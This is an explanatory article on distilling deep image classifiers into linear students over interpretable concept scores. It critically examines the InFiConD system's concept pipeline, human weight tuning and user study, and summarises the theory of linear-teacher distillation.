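# Distilling deep networks into linear models over interpretable concepts

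## What are a teacher, a linear student and a concept vector?

Knowledge distillation is the training of one model to reproduce the outputs of another. Engineers mostly use it to shrink models, for example to get most of the accuracy of a very large network from one that fits on a phone. A smaller line of research uses it to get a model that a person can read. The large network is the teacher, and the linear student is a single weighted sum over named concepts, such as "wheel" or "fur". The teacher's millions of weights can't be read this way, but anyone can look up how much weight the student puts on "wheel" when it scores the class "bicycle".

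### Classifiers and their soft outputs

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. A deep network does this by passing the input, such as the pixels of a photograph, through a long series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers produced by the layers between the input and the output are called activations. The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, which can take any value. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. The class with the highest probability is the prediction.

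A network's probabilities for classes other than the top one are informative, though most users ignore them. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, give the example of a photograph of a BMW. A good network gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than the probability it gives "carrot". The label "BMW" doesn't contain this information. Hinton and colleagues call the full set of probabilities "soft targets", and they control the softness by dividing every logit by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax. Suppose the logits are 5 for the BMW, 2 for the garbage truck and 0 for the carrot. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%. At T = 4 they are about 57%, 27% and 16%. The order is unchanged, but the small differences are now big enough to affect training.

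### Distillation

Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) compressed large ensembles (many models whose predictions are averaged) into smaller, faster models, aiming to run them on devices as small as hearing aids. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2014) describes the procedure. The experimenter runs unlabelled data through the large model, records its scores, and trains the small model on those scores without using the original labels. In the 2006 work, some of the small networks had a thousand times fewer parameters than the ensembles they imitated and were often just as accurate.

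Hinton and colleagues added the temperature and gave the method its present name. Their student minimises a weighted average of two errors, one against the teacher's soft targets and one, with a much lower weight, against the true labels. In an early experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets at a temperature of 20. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected a single number, the bias for the class "3", the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. Its only information about 3s during training came from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

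Ba and Caruana trained the student to match the teacher's logits directly, without the softmax, by minimising the squared difference, because probabilities lose information. Logits of 10, 20 and 30 give exactly the same probabilities as logits of −10, 0 and 10, even though the teacher's outputs for the two inputs differ. Hinton and colleagues show that matching soft targets amounts to matching logits when the temperature is high and each input's logits are shifted to average zero.

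Both recipes need only the output of the teacher's last layer. *Integrating Knowledge Distillation Methods* (2026) calls this response-based distillation and describes it as the earliest and most straightforward kind. It works on a black box, as *BicKD* (2026) notes, whereas feature-based distillation also matches the teacher's intermediate layers and so needs access to them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (Mansourian, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2025) lists as a limitation that matching the final outputs gives no insight into those layers. A linear student has no hidden layers to align with the teacher's, so response-based distillation is almost the only option.

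### Two things called a "concept vector"

The literature uses "concept vector" for both a direction in a network's activation space and a list of scores for how much "wheel", "fur" and so on a single input contains. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) uses the phrase for directions, while *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses "a vector of k concepts" for the scores. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) has the clearest notation for distinguishing them, with directions in one matrix, one row per concept, and scores in another, one row per image. A concept direction belongs to the network and stays the same for every image. Its length is the width of the layer, often a couple of thousand numbers. The list of scores has one number per concept and changes with every image.

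The standard way to find a concept's direction comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the term "concept activation vector" for that direction. To get one for "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both through the network, and records the activations at one chosen layer. Each photograph becomes a point in a space with one dimension per activation. A linear classifier then finds a flat boundary between the striped points and the random ones. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to that boundary and points to the striped side. The sets can be small. Kim and colleagues report experiments with 30 images from a search engine, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 50 pairs per concept.

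The procedure finds a boundary, and therefore a direction, even between two sets of random images, but that direction doesn't represent a concept. Kim and colleagues guarded against this by refitting each direction, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and keeping only concepts whose measured effect on the network's predictions was consistent across the runs.

Kim and colleagues used their directions to measure how sensitive a network's prediction is to a concept. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used them to produce scores. If a is the image's list of activations and d the concept direction, then

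score = (a · d) / ‖d‖²

where a · d multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖d‖² is the same operation applied to d and itself. Take a layer with only two numbers, a direction d = (2, 1) and an image with activations a = (3, 4). The score is (3×2 + 4×1) / (2×2 + 1×1) = 10/5 = 2. An image with activations (−1, 2) scores 0, because its activations lie at right angles to the direction.

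Collecting example images for hundreds of concepts is slow, but CLIP can produce a concept direction from a word alone. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which map images and text to vectors in the same space. Training on 400 million captioned images pushed the encoders to give matching pairs in each batch a high cosine similarity and mismatched pairs a low one. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one, so it runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between them. To score a photograph for "stripes", one encodes the photograph and the word, then takes the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The word's vector is the concept direction.

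This also works for networks trained without captions. In *Text2Concept* (2023), Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues trained one linear layer to translate an ordinary image network's activations into CLIP's space, then compared the translated activations with encoded text. Yuksekgonul and colleagues considered CLIP less reliable for specialist terms such as "blue whitish veils", a sign that dermatologists look for in melanoma.

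The concept encoder is the component that produces the scores, whichever route is used. It is usually a deep network, as opaque as any other.

### The linear student

The student takes the concept scores c_1, c_2, … of an input and computes, for each class j,

score of class j = b_j + Σ_k w_jk c_k

Here w_jk is the weight of concept k for class j, and the bias b_j is the score of class j before any concept contributes. The student has no hidden layer. Its class scores are logits, which a softmax turns into probabilities.

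Suppose a student uses three concepts, and the encoder scores a photograph 0.9 for "wheel", 0.1 for "wing" and 0.7 for "handlebar". The sums below use invented weights.

| Class | Bias | Wheel (0.9) | Wing (0.1) | Handlebar (0.7) | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | −1.0 | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | −1 × 0.1 = −0.1 | 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 | 2.8 | 79% |
| Car | 0.0 | 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 | −1 × 0.1 = −0.1 | −2 × 0.7 = −1.4 | 1.2 | 16% |
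| Aeroplane | −0.5 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 | −1 × 0.7 = −0.7 | 0.1 | 5% |

The table shows exactly why the student predicts "bicycle". Wheels alone favour "car", but the handlebar score changes the prediction. If that score were zero, the three class scores would be 0.7, 2.6 and 0.8, and the student would predict "car". The linear form is attractive because it shows exactly how the concept scores produce a prediction, but it doesn't explain why the encoder gave "handlebar" a score of 0.7.

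Distillation adjusts the student's weights and biases until its outputs are close to the teacher's on many inputs. InFiConD, an interactive system from 2024, builds students of this kind.

### Two close relatives

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts, then predicts the label from them alone. Koh and colleagues train theirs to predict both, using images that people have annotated with concepts as well as labels. Their bird classifier predicts 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and a single linear layer uses these to predict which of 200 species the bird belongs to. In 2020 its best variant misclassified 19.9% of test birds, while a comparable network without concepts misclassified 17.5%. The part that predicts the label need not be linear, and Koh and colleagues used a small three-layer network for it when grading knee X-rays.

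Few datasets come with concept annotations. Yuksekgonul and colleagues worked around this in 2022 with the post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which keeps an existing network frozen, computes concept scores from its activations using directions found elsewhere, and fits only a sparse linear layer on those scores. The result is almost a linear student, but the linear layer trains on the true labels rather than the network's outputs.

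A linear probe classifies from a layer's activations directly, without using concepts. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a linear classifier to the activations of each layer without altering the network, and compared these probes to thermometers. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, probe error fell from 94% at the first block they measured to 31% at the last, so the classes became steadily easier to separate with depth.

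| Model | Input to the final layer | What training matches |
|---|---|---|
| Linear student | Concept scores | The teacher's outputs, sometimes the true labels too |
| Concept bottleneck model | Predicted concepts | Concept annotations and true labels |
| Post-hoc concept bottleneck model | Concept scores read from a frozen network | True labels |
| Linear probe | Raw activations | True labels |

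The probe and the student are more similar than the table suggests. If the concept scores come from the projection formula above, each score is a weighted sum of activations, so the student's output for each class is too. The student is therefore a linear probe whose weights for each class must be a weighted sum of the concept directions. This restriction is severe with three directions in a 2,048-dimensional space, but it disappears with 2,048 independent directions, whatever concepts they are named after. This freedom in the weights is one source of leakage, in which concept scores carry label information that is not part of what the concepts mean. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) found that even random directions can give competitive accuracy.

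### Fidelity, accuracy and capacity

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model's prediction matches the true label. Fidelity is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's. If the photograph above shows a car but the teacher and student both predict "bicycle", that prediction raises the student's fidelity and lowers its accuracy.

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measures fidelity in two ways. Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs on which the teacher and student pick the same class. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the probabilities they give to all the classes, and is zero only when those probabilities are identical. If the teacher gives the photograph a probability of 85% for bicycle, 10% for car and 5% for aeroplane, the two models agree on the top class and the divergence is small, about 0.015.

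An accurate student can agree with an accurate teacher on most inputs without having copied it. Stanton and colleagues point out that a model with 75% accuracy and one with 95% must agree on at least 70% of inputs, even if the models are unrelated. To account for this, they distil a second student from an independent teacher and measure its agreement with the first teacher. Only agreement beyond that level is evidence that the first student copied its teacher.

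High fidelity proved hard to reach. Stanton and colleagues distilled a small digit-recognising network into a student with the same architecture and got over 99% agreement. With ResNet-56, a larger network, and photographs in 100 classes, agreement was far lower. Adding synthetic training images raised the student's fidelity but lowered its accuracy, which makes sense because a student can be more accurate than its teacher only by disagreeing with it. When the teacher was stronger, an ensemble of three networks, fidelity and accuracy rose together. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the two in language models. Neither measure can replace the other, and a student meant to explain its teacher needs fidelity.

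Capacity is the range of input-output functions that a model can represent. Training may fail to find a function even when the model has the capacity for it. On a speech-recognition task in 2014, Ba and Caruana's network with a single hidden layer of 8,000 units had an error rate of 23.1% when trained on the labels and 21.6% when trained to mimic an ensemble of deep networks, with about the same number of parameters both times. Stanton and colleagues could rule out capacity as the main cause of their students' low fidelity because student and teacher had the same architecture. Capacity can limit a linear student, however, because it can represent only weighted sums of a given set of concept scores. No amount of training will let it represent a class that requires "striped" or "spotted" but not both.

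## How is a deep network distilled into a single-layer student?

A linear student has no layers in which to build features, so its accuracy depends heavily on the concept scores it starts from. *InFiConD* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a full pipeline for producing those scores. It distills a large image classifier into 20 linear students and provides an interface for adjusting the students without writing code. *InterVLS* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) described most of the method some months earlier, and *INFICOND* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) is a revised account of the same system and user study. The general idea appeared slightly earlier in *ConceptDistil* (Bento, Moreira and colleagues, 2022), which combined a model that predicts concepts with a second model that imitates a black-box classifier.

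### The teacher

The teacher is Q2L, which *Query2Label* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced for photographs that contain several things at once. A picture of a dog on a sofa belongs to both the "dog" and "sofa" classes, so the class probabilities shouldn't have to sum to 100% as they do under a softmax. Q2L instead passes each class's logit z through a sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), so the class's probability doesn't depend on the other classes' logits.

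In the standard version of Q2L, an image network turns a 448 × 448 pixel photograph into a 14 × 14 grid, with 2,432 numbers at each position. Q2L also has one learned vector per class, called the "query". Attention layers compare the query for "dog" with every position in the grid and average the positions, giving most weight to those that match. A last linear layer and the sigmoid turn the result into a probability that the photograph contains a dog. The weighting lets the network detect a small dog in one corner, whose signal a plain average over the grid would dilute.

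Huang and colleagues used PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with 20 classes such as "sheep", "bicycle" and "sofa". Accuracy on it is usually measured by average precision, or AP. The AP for "dog" is calculated by ranking all the photographs by their dog score, finding the share of photographs up to and including each one with a dog that contain dogs, and averaging those shares. If there are three photographs with dogs and they rank first, second and fourth, the shares are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the AP is 91.7%. AP depends only on the order, so a model can have a perfect AP even if its probabilities are badly wrong. Liu and colleagues reported a mean AP of 96.6% over the 20 classes on the official test set.

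### From a photograph to 584 numbers

The students take as input 584 concept scores for each photograph, one for each word in a fixed concept set, rather than the photograph itself. Huang and colleagues compute these scores with CLIP-S4, a network built to divide images into meaningful regions and match the regions to words (He, Jamonnak and colleagues, 2023).

CLIP-S4 gives every pixel a vector of length one, groups pixels with similar vectors into segments, and averages the vectors within each segment. He and colleagues trained it without human labels, using a loss with three terms. The first pulls a pixel's vector towards segments in the same visually coherent region and pushes it away from other segments. The second rewards a high cosine similarity between a segment's vector and the original CLIP's vector for the same patch. The third rewards CLIP-S4 for sorting segments into the same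 classes as CLIP does. These classes are a list of named ones, such as "bird" and "cat", plus 64 unnamed clusters that CLIP-S4 finds during training. Because the segment vectors end up close to CLIP's own space, one can compare them with the vectors CLIP's text encoder produces for words.

If v_s is the vector of segment s and t_k is the vector of the word for concept k, the score of concept k is

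c_k = max(0, max_s cos(v_s, t_k))

The method compares the concept with every segment, keeps the score of the best match, and sets it to zero if it is negative. The following example uses an invented photograph with three segments.

| Concept | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.31 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.31 |
| Grass | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Wing | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.06 | 0 |

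Taking the maximum has drawbacks. The score for "dog" is the same for one dog as for six, and it doesn't show where the dog is or what is next to it. A single segment that CLIP-S4 mistakes for a dog is also enough to produce a high score. Such mistakes aren't rare. On the 59 most common classes of Pascal Context, a dataset with a label for every pixel, He and colleagues found that CLIP-S4 labelled 53.7% of pixels correctly, and choosing among 584 words is presumably harder.

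The concept scores do not depend on the teacher, Q2L, because the concept directions are in CLIP-S4's space, not Q2L's. Huang and colleagues nevertheless describe this step as externalising the pretrained model's knowledge. Q2L is used only in the next step, to provide target outputs.

### Training the students

Each of the 20 classes has its own student with 584 weights. Together, the students are mathematically equivalent to one linear layer with 20 outputs and 11,680 weights, because the outputs share only their inputs. Huang and colleagues present them as an ensemble of simple models that avoids widening the capacity gap between student and teacher, but splitting the layer adds no capacity. It does make it possible to retrain the "sofa" student without changing the "dog" student.

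The loss for one class is

L = BCE(student, teacher) + λ Σ_k |w_k|

BCE is binary cross-entropy. If the teacher gives the class a probability q and the student gives it p, then

BCE = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p equals q. If the teacher says 0.9 and the student says 0.8, the BCE is 0.362, against a minimum of 0.325. The targets are Q2L's outputs, and the true labels don't appear in the loss at all.

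The second term, an L1 penalty, grows with the total size of the weights. It discourages small weights on hundreds of barely relevant concepts, which would make the student hard to read. Huang and colleagues set λ to 0.0001, so a weight of 1.2 adds only 0.00012 to the loss. They don't report how many of the 584 weights end up near zero, so it is unclear how sparse the students are.

Training on 10,582 photographs for 10 epochs (passes through the data) took about 30 seconds, not counting the time CLIP-S4 needs to process the photographs. Huang and colleagues also used batch normalisation, which rescales values by the mean and spread of the current batch. After training, the rescaling is fixed, so the student is still linear. Depending on where the rescaling is applied, though, it may help determine a concept's effect, along with the weight that the interface displays.

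The resulting weights can be sensible. In Huang and colleagues' 2023 version, the three largest weights for the class "person" were 1.2 for "trouser", 1.1 for "hair" and 0.95 for "helmet".

### How accurate were they?

Huang and colleagues give figures for eight of the 20 classes. The potted plant figure comes from the 2023 version and the rest from the 2024 version. The bicycle levels are calculated from the reported gap and the final score.

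| Class | Student AP | Teacher AP | Difference | Student AP after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potted plant | 52 | 48 | +4 | not reported |
| Sheep | 96.25 | 95.31 | +0.94 | 97.10 |
| Horse | 98.18 | 98.03 | +0.15 | not reported |
| Bird | 99.84 | 99.74 | +0.10 | not reported |
| TV monitor | about 95 | about 96 | −1.41 | 0.77 above the teacher |
| Bicycle | 94.87 | 96.76 | −1.89 | 96.82 |
| Dog | 90.72 | 99.94 | −9.22 | 94 |
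| Sofa | 60 | 77 | −17 | 67 |

A weighted sum gets impressively close to a transformer on several classes, but these are only a selection of the 20. There is no average over all 20, so it's impossible to tell whether the typical student resembles the one for "horse" or the one for "sofa".

The teacher also scored lower here than Liu and colleagues reported. On the official test set, they measured 89.3% for sofas and 88.4% for potted plants, against the 77% and 48% in the table. Their figure for sheep was 98.8%, higher than the linear student reached even after tuning. The two evaluations used different photographs, and Huang and colleagues don't say which version of Q2L they ran or how they trained it, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Beating this teacher therefore doesn't mean the student beat the state of the art.

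Two comparisons would have made the results much easier to interpret. One is a linear model with the same 584 inputs, trained on the true labels. Without it, it is unclear whether Q2L contributed anything that the labels wouldn't have. The other is a control with 584 random words in place of the chosen ones. If the student remained about as accurate with random words, the concept names would explain little about why it works. Huang and colleagues still listed comparisons with existing methods as future work in 2026.

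### Adjusting a student by hand

Because the student is a list of named weights, a person can look for weights that seem wrong. InFiConD's interface shows the photographs that the teacher gets right and the student gets wrong, ranks the concepts by weight, and plots how the student's performance would change if each concept's weight rose or fell. The user then marks concepts to "uptune" or "downtune".

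The system then converts the marks into bounds. According to Huang and colleagues (2023), the weight of an uptuned concept must stay at or above 1.1 times its original value, and the weight of a downtuned concept must stay at or below 0.9 times its original value. In the student for "tv monitor", the concept "crt screen" had a weight of 0.165, so uptuning it would require a weight of at least 0.1815. The student then trains for a few more epochs on the same loss, within these bounds and those from earlier rounds. If each round starts from the weights the last one produced, 14 rounds of uptuning would multiply a weight by at least 3.8.

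Huang and colleagues call these "soft constraints", but constraints that the weights can never cross are normally called hard. The multiplication also works only for positive weights. For example, uptuning a weight of −0.2 sets a lower bound of −0.22, which the weight already satisfies, so the weight need not increase.

The 2024 walk-through follows an invented user, Sam, who has no technical training. Sam finds that the sofa student's miss rate is 9.62 percentage points higher than the teacher's. He uptunes "sofa" and "armchair", and AP rises by 2.10 points. The student now misses fewer sofas but raises more false alarms, so he downtunes "trouser", "notebook", "steering wheel", "dog" and "pillow", which adds another 1.42 points. After 14 rounds, the student has improved from 60% to 67%. For dogs, uptuning "dog" alone adds 2.02 points. Also uptuning "fur" and downtuning "grass", "terraces"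 and "apron" adds another 0.48, and eight rounds take the student from 90.72% to 94%. The students still trail the teacher by 10 points for sofas and about 6 for dogs.

Some of the repairs have an obvious reason. The tv monitor student gave "bookcase" and "shop" more weight than "crt screen". The appendix to *INFICOND* suggests that many of the training photographs of monitors also showed a bookcase or a shop. A person can see that a bookcase isn't evidence of a television, despite this correlation in the training data.

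The accounts sometimes differ on what caused an improvement. In the 2023 version, Sam begins the bicycle repair by uptuning "bicycle" and downtuning "wheel". In the 2024 version, he uptunes "bicycle" but decides to leave "wheel" alone. Both versions report a gain of 1.83 points.

### The user study

Huang and colleagues then asked ten computer science graduate students, none of them experts in distillation, to do the same for bicycles and TV monitors. All ten produced linear student models that beat the teacher on both classes.

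| | Bicycle | TV monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 7 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Mean rounds of tuning | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Mean gain in AP | 1.91 points | 2.04 points |
| Gap to close (from the walk-through) | 1.89 points | 1.41 points |

This result is weaker than it sounds, because each participant tuned the student until its AP passed the teacher's, and then the task ended. (Huang and colleagues say in the 2026 version that matching the teacher was enough.) This stopping rule explains why the average gain on bicycles was almost exactly the size of the gap, with a standard deviation of only 0.04 points. The time and the number of rounds are more informative, because they show that the interface is quick to use. Both classes also started within two points of the teacher, so the study did not test whether participants could close a larger gap, such as the one for "sofa".

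On a seven-point scale, nine of the ten participants gave the system the top score for ease of use, and eight gave the top score for how easy the concepts were to understand. They were less sure that the view comparing student and teacher helped them find the root causes of errors, and two rated its help with this 3 out of 7. Huang and colleagues write that no participant reported being confused by a concept, but they also quote one who wasn't sure what "set of instruments" meant and had to look at example photographs.

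The study had no control group. A group that clicked on concepts at random, or that pressed the button without marking any, would have shown how much of the gain came from the participants' choices.

### Can a bound on the weights improve the student?

One reason to worry about that missing control is that Huang and colleagues motivate concept tuning by the student's "convergence to a local minimum". A local minimum is a setting of the weights where any small change increases the loss, although a better setting exists further away. Deep networks can have local minima, and if a student were stuck in one, human intervention might well get it out.

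But this student can't get stuck in that way, because its loss is convex. Write z for the student's logit on one photograph and q for the teacher's probability. With p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the cross-entropy simplifies to

BCE = log(1 + e^z) − q z

The slope of this curve is p − q, and it changes at the rate p(1 − p), which is always positive. So the curve bends upwards everywhere, which makes it convex in z. The concept scores are fixed, so z is a weighted sum of the parameters being trained, and the function is convex in those parameters too. Summing over 10,582 photographs keeps it convex, and so does adding the L1 penalty, which is a V-shaped function of each weight. Any local minimum of the total is therefore also a global minimum.

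The bounds only remove possible settings of the weights, so the lowest loss within them can't be lower than the lowest loss without them. This holds for any loss function. Convexity matters because it means training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, which the bounds might otherwise help the student avoid. If the best weight for "crt screen" is 0.165, a fully trained student with a lower bound of 0.1815 will imitate the teacher either as well as it would without the bound or slightly worse.

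If batch normalisation includes a learned multiplier for each concept, the training problem is no longer strictly convex. But the student can still represent only weighted sums of the same 584 scores, and Huang and colleagues give no evidence that training got stuck at a poor solution.

Yet AP went up. Training minimises the disagreement with Q2L on the training photographs, whereas AP measures the ranking against the true labels. That leaves three possible explanations, and all of them could be true.

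The simplest explanation is that training hadn't finished. With 10,582 photographs in batches of 2,084, an epoch has five or six steps, so ten epochs have 50 to 60. The optimiser was Adam, which typically moves each weight by up to about the learning rate at each step, and the learning rate was 0.2. The weight of 0.165 on "crt screen" is smaller than one full step, so the order of the smaller weights could be partly an accident of when training stopped. Every round of tuning also includes more training, and the sofa student got 14 rounds. Running the same number of extra epochs without any bounds would show how much the extra training contributes, and would take perhaps a minute of computing. Huang and colleagues don't report doing this.

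They would presumably credit human knowledge, which is a reasonable explanation. A person who downtunes "bookcase" supplies a fact about televisions that isn't in the loss. The student then fits the teacher's outputs on the training photographs less closely but may do better on new ones. Statisticians do something similar when they use prior knowledge to restrict a model.

The users may also have fitted the students to the evaluation photographs. The interface shows how AP would change with each weight, and users adjust the weights using these curves, check the new AP, and repeat until it's high enough. Huang and colleagues mention 10,582 training and 1,449 validation photographs, but no third set whose results the users never see. A few photographs can change the outcome. In the walk-through, the bicycle student at first missed 8.06 percentage points more of the bicycles than the teacher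 did, and later 3.23, which would correspond to 5 and 2 photographs out of 62. The student ended ahead of the teacher by 0.06 points of AP, and I expect some of that margin to vanish on new photographs.

### Imitating the teacher or beating it

A student can be more accurate than its teacher only by disagreeing with it, so the study's condition for finishing rewarded accuracy rather than fidelity. That's fine for building a good sofa detector, but a problem for learning how Q2L detects sofas. If Q2L does rely on bookcases to recognise televisions, a faithful student should put weight on "bookcase", and downtuning that concept hides the reliance. Huang and colleagues presented the 2023 system as a tool for understanding and improving the target model, but tuning changes the surrogate and leaves Q2L unchanged. By 2024 they described the system as a way to build students, which fits the method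 better. They still reported no overall measure of how often student and teacher agree, before or after tuning.

### Where the capacity went

The student can find sofas because CLIP-S4 does most of the image processing beforehand. A weighted sum of raw pixels would do very badly at this task. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their approach as shifting "the heavy lifting to a pre-processing step". They liken CLIP-S4 to a "teacher assistant", but that term usually means a mid-sized network that learns from the teacher and then trains the student. CLIP-S4 was trained using CLIP, not the outputs of the teacher, Q2L.

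They also point out that the mapping from photographs to concept scores has to run only once. This holds while someone is tuning a student on a fixed set of photographs, and it makes each round quick. Once the student is in use, each new photograph needs its own 584 scores, which requires running CLIP-S4, grouping the pixels into segments and comparing every segment with every word. Only the word vectors can be stored in advance.

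The main part of CLIP-S4 is a ResNet-50 with about 25 million weights, while the 20 students have 11,680 in total. The linear part is therefore less than 0.05% of the full model that must run. This undercuts one of the main reasons Huang and colleagues give for distillation, which is to get large models onto devices with little computing power. The 2023 paper suggests mobile phones. CLIP-S4 and the students together may well need less computation than Q2L, but no one has reported the comparison, and any saving would come from using a smaller deep network, not from the linear layer.

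### When the concept is the class

The concept set makes the student's task even easier because it includes the classes to be predicted. In the walk-throughs, the student for the class "dog" has a concept called "dog", and the same is true of "sofa", "bicycle" and "tv monitor". This overlap is unsurprising given where the concepts come from. Huang and colleagues credit the list to *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which assembled a large collection of labelled images to test what individual units in a network respond to. That collection has names for 234 parts, 47 textures and 584 objects. The number of objects matches the size of the concept set, which suggests that Huang and colleagues used the object names. Bau and colleagues drew those names partly from Pascal Context, which relabels PASCAL VOC photographs.

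The most influential concept for the class "dog" was "dog". This explains little, since it means only that the student predicts a dog when a deep network detects one in part of the photograph. The "person" student is much more informative because it relies on concepts such as trousers, hair and helmets.

In all four repairs, Sam's first step includes raising the weight on the concept with the same name as the class. If that weight were raised far enough, the sofa student would in effect use a single score, how well some segment matches the word "sofa", which CLIP-S4 can compute without a teacher, a student or a user. According to the performance curve, raising the weight on "sofa" still further would take the sofa student to about 70%, so the trained student seems to have given this score too little weight. The natural baseline is the AP from ranking the photographs by that score alone, which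 Huang and colleagues don't report.

A concept set can include class names, but the CB2 project bans them from its own. Without the concept "sofa", a student would have to recognise sofas from things like cushions, armrests and living rooms, so its weights would reflect something about what a sofa looks like.

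## What does a linear student gain from a teacher's outputs?

Huang and colleagues train InFiConD's students only on the probabilities that Q2L assigns to classes such as "sofa". Each probability gives a linear model more information than a label would.

### One probability gives one equation

Take a student for a single class, with weights w, concept scores c, bias b and a sigmoid output. If the teacher gives a photograph a probability of 0.7, the student matches it only when

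w·c + b = log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.847

Matching the teacher's probability on an example fixes the value of w·c + b. The concept scores c are known, so this gives a linear equation in the weights w and the bias b. Matching a "yes" label requires only that the student's probability exceed 50%, which means w·c + b > 0. This inequality rules out half of the possible settings of the weights and bias, while the equation rules out almost all of them.

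Here is an invented student for "bicycle" with two concepts, so it has three unknowns.

| Photograph | Wheel | Wing | Teacher's probability | From the teacher | From the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | w₁ + b = 0.847 | w₁ + b > 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | w₂ + b = −1.386 | w₂ + b < 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | w₁ + w₂ + b = −0.405 | w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 |

The only solution to the three equations is a weight of 0.98 for "wheel", a weight of −1.25 for "wing" and a bias of −0.13. The inequalities have infinitely many solutions, including this one and weights of 1 and −5 with a bias of 3. A student with the second set of values would give a photograph with neither wheels nor wings a 95% chance of showing a bicycle, while one with the first would give it 47%. Without a penalty on the weights, training on the labels alone doesn't settle on any solution and has to be stopped, because multiplying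 both weights and the bias by ten makes every correct prediction more confident and lowers the loss further.

A student with 584 concepts has 585 unknowns, counting the intercept. If the teacher's logit were itself a weighted sum of the same scores, 585 photographs with independent scores would determine the student exactly. *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) demonstrated this with a linear teacher that had 1,600 inputs and had memorised random labels. The student's weights were solved for using the teacher's logits on part of the data. Because the labels were random, those in one part of the data could not be used to predict the rest. But once there were enough logits to identify the teacher, the student matched it on all the data, including the memorised labels of examples the student had never seen.

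The equations are less useful in practice when the teacher is nearly certain. Probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.999999 correspond to logits of 9.2 and 13.8, which would require quite different weights, but a student close to either probability has almost no loss left. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 10 gives probabilities of 0.72 and 0.80, which are far enough apart for the student to learn the difference easily. In another experiment, with small transformers, Behrens and Zdeborová found that at a temperature of 0.1 the student's performance no longer depended on which teacher it had.

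### What a linear student recovers from a linear teacher

In *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, Phuong and Lampert (2019) gave an early mathematical account of this case. Their teacher and student are both linear binary classifiers with no bias term. The student starts with zero weights and minimises the cross-entropy against the teacher's probabilities by gradient descent, with steps small enough to treat as continuous. Its "transfer risk" is the probability that it picks a different class from the teacher on a new input, so the theory covers the student's fidelity to the teacher rather than its accuracy.

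Let d be the number of inputs and n the number of training examples. Phuong and Lampert prove that the student ends up with exactly the teacher's weights if n is at least d. With fewer examples, it ends up with

ŵ = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ w*

where w* is the teacher's weight vector and X holds one training example per column. This is the projection of w* onto the span of the training examples, meaning the set of all their weighted sums. Every step of gradient descent adds some multiple of the training examples to the weights, so the weights can never leave the span, and the projection is the point in it closest to w*. If a teacher has weights of 3 for "wheel" and 4 for "wing", and the only training photograph has scores of 1 and 0, the student learns weights of 3 and 0. It copies the teacher on wheels and learns nothing about wings.

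How often the student disagrees with the teacher when n is below d depends on the angles between the inputs and w*. An input at 90° lies on the teacher's decision boundary, and one at 0° is as far from the boundary as an input of its length can be. (The angle ignores sign, so it is never more than 90°.) Let p(θ) be the share of inputs with an angle of θ or more. Then, for any angle β,

expected transfer risk ≤ p(β) + p(90° − β)ⁿ

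The proof starts with a single training example whose angle to the teacher's weights, w*, is less than 90° − β. A student trained on that example alone would have weights pointing along it. More examples can only bring the student's weights closer to the teacher's, so they stay within 90° − β of w*. A test input within β of w* is then less than 90° from the student's weights too, and the two models put it in the same class. A mistake therefore requires either a test input beyond β, which has probability p(β), or all n training examples to be beyond 90° − β.

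The bound falls quickly when the classes are well separated. Suppose no input is more than 60° from the teacher's weights and half are more than 30° away. With β just above 60°, the first term is zero and the second is about 0.5ⁿ, so ten examples bring the bound to about 0.1%, however many input features the model has. Without such a margin, if inputs become rare enough near the boundary that p(θ) falls at least as fast as (1 − θ/90°)^κ, the bound falls roughly as (log n / n)^κ.

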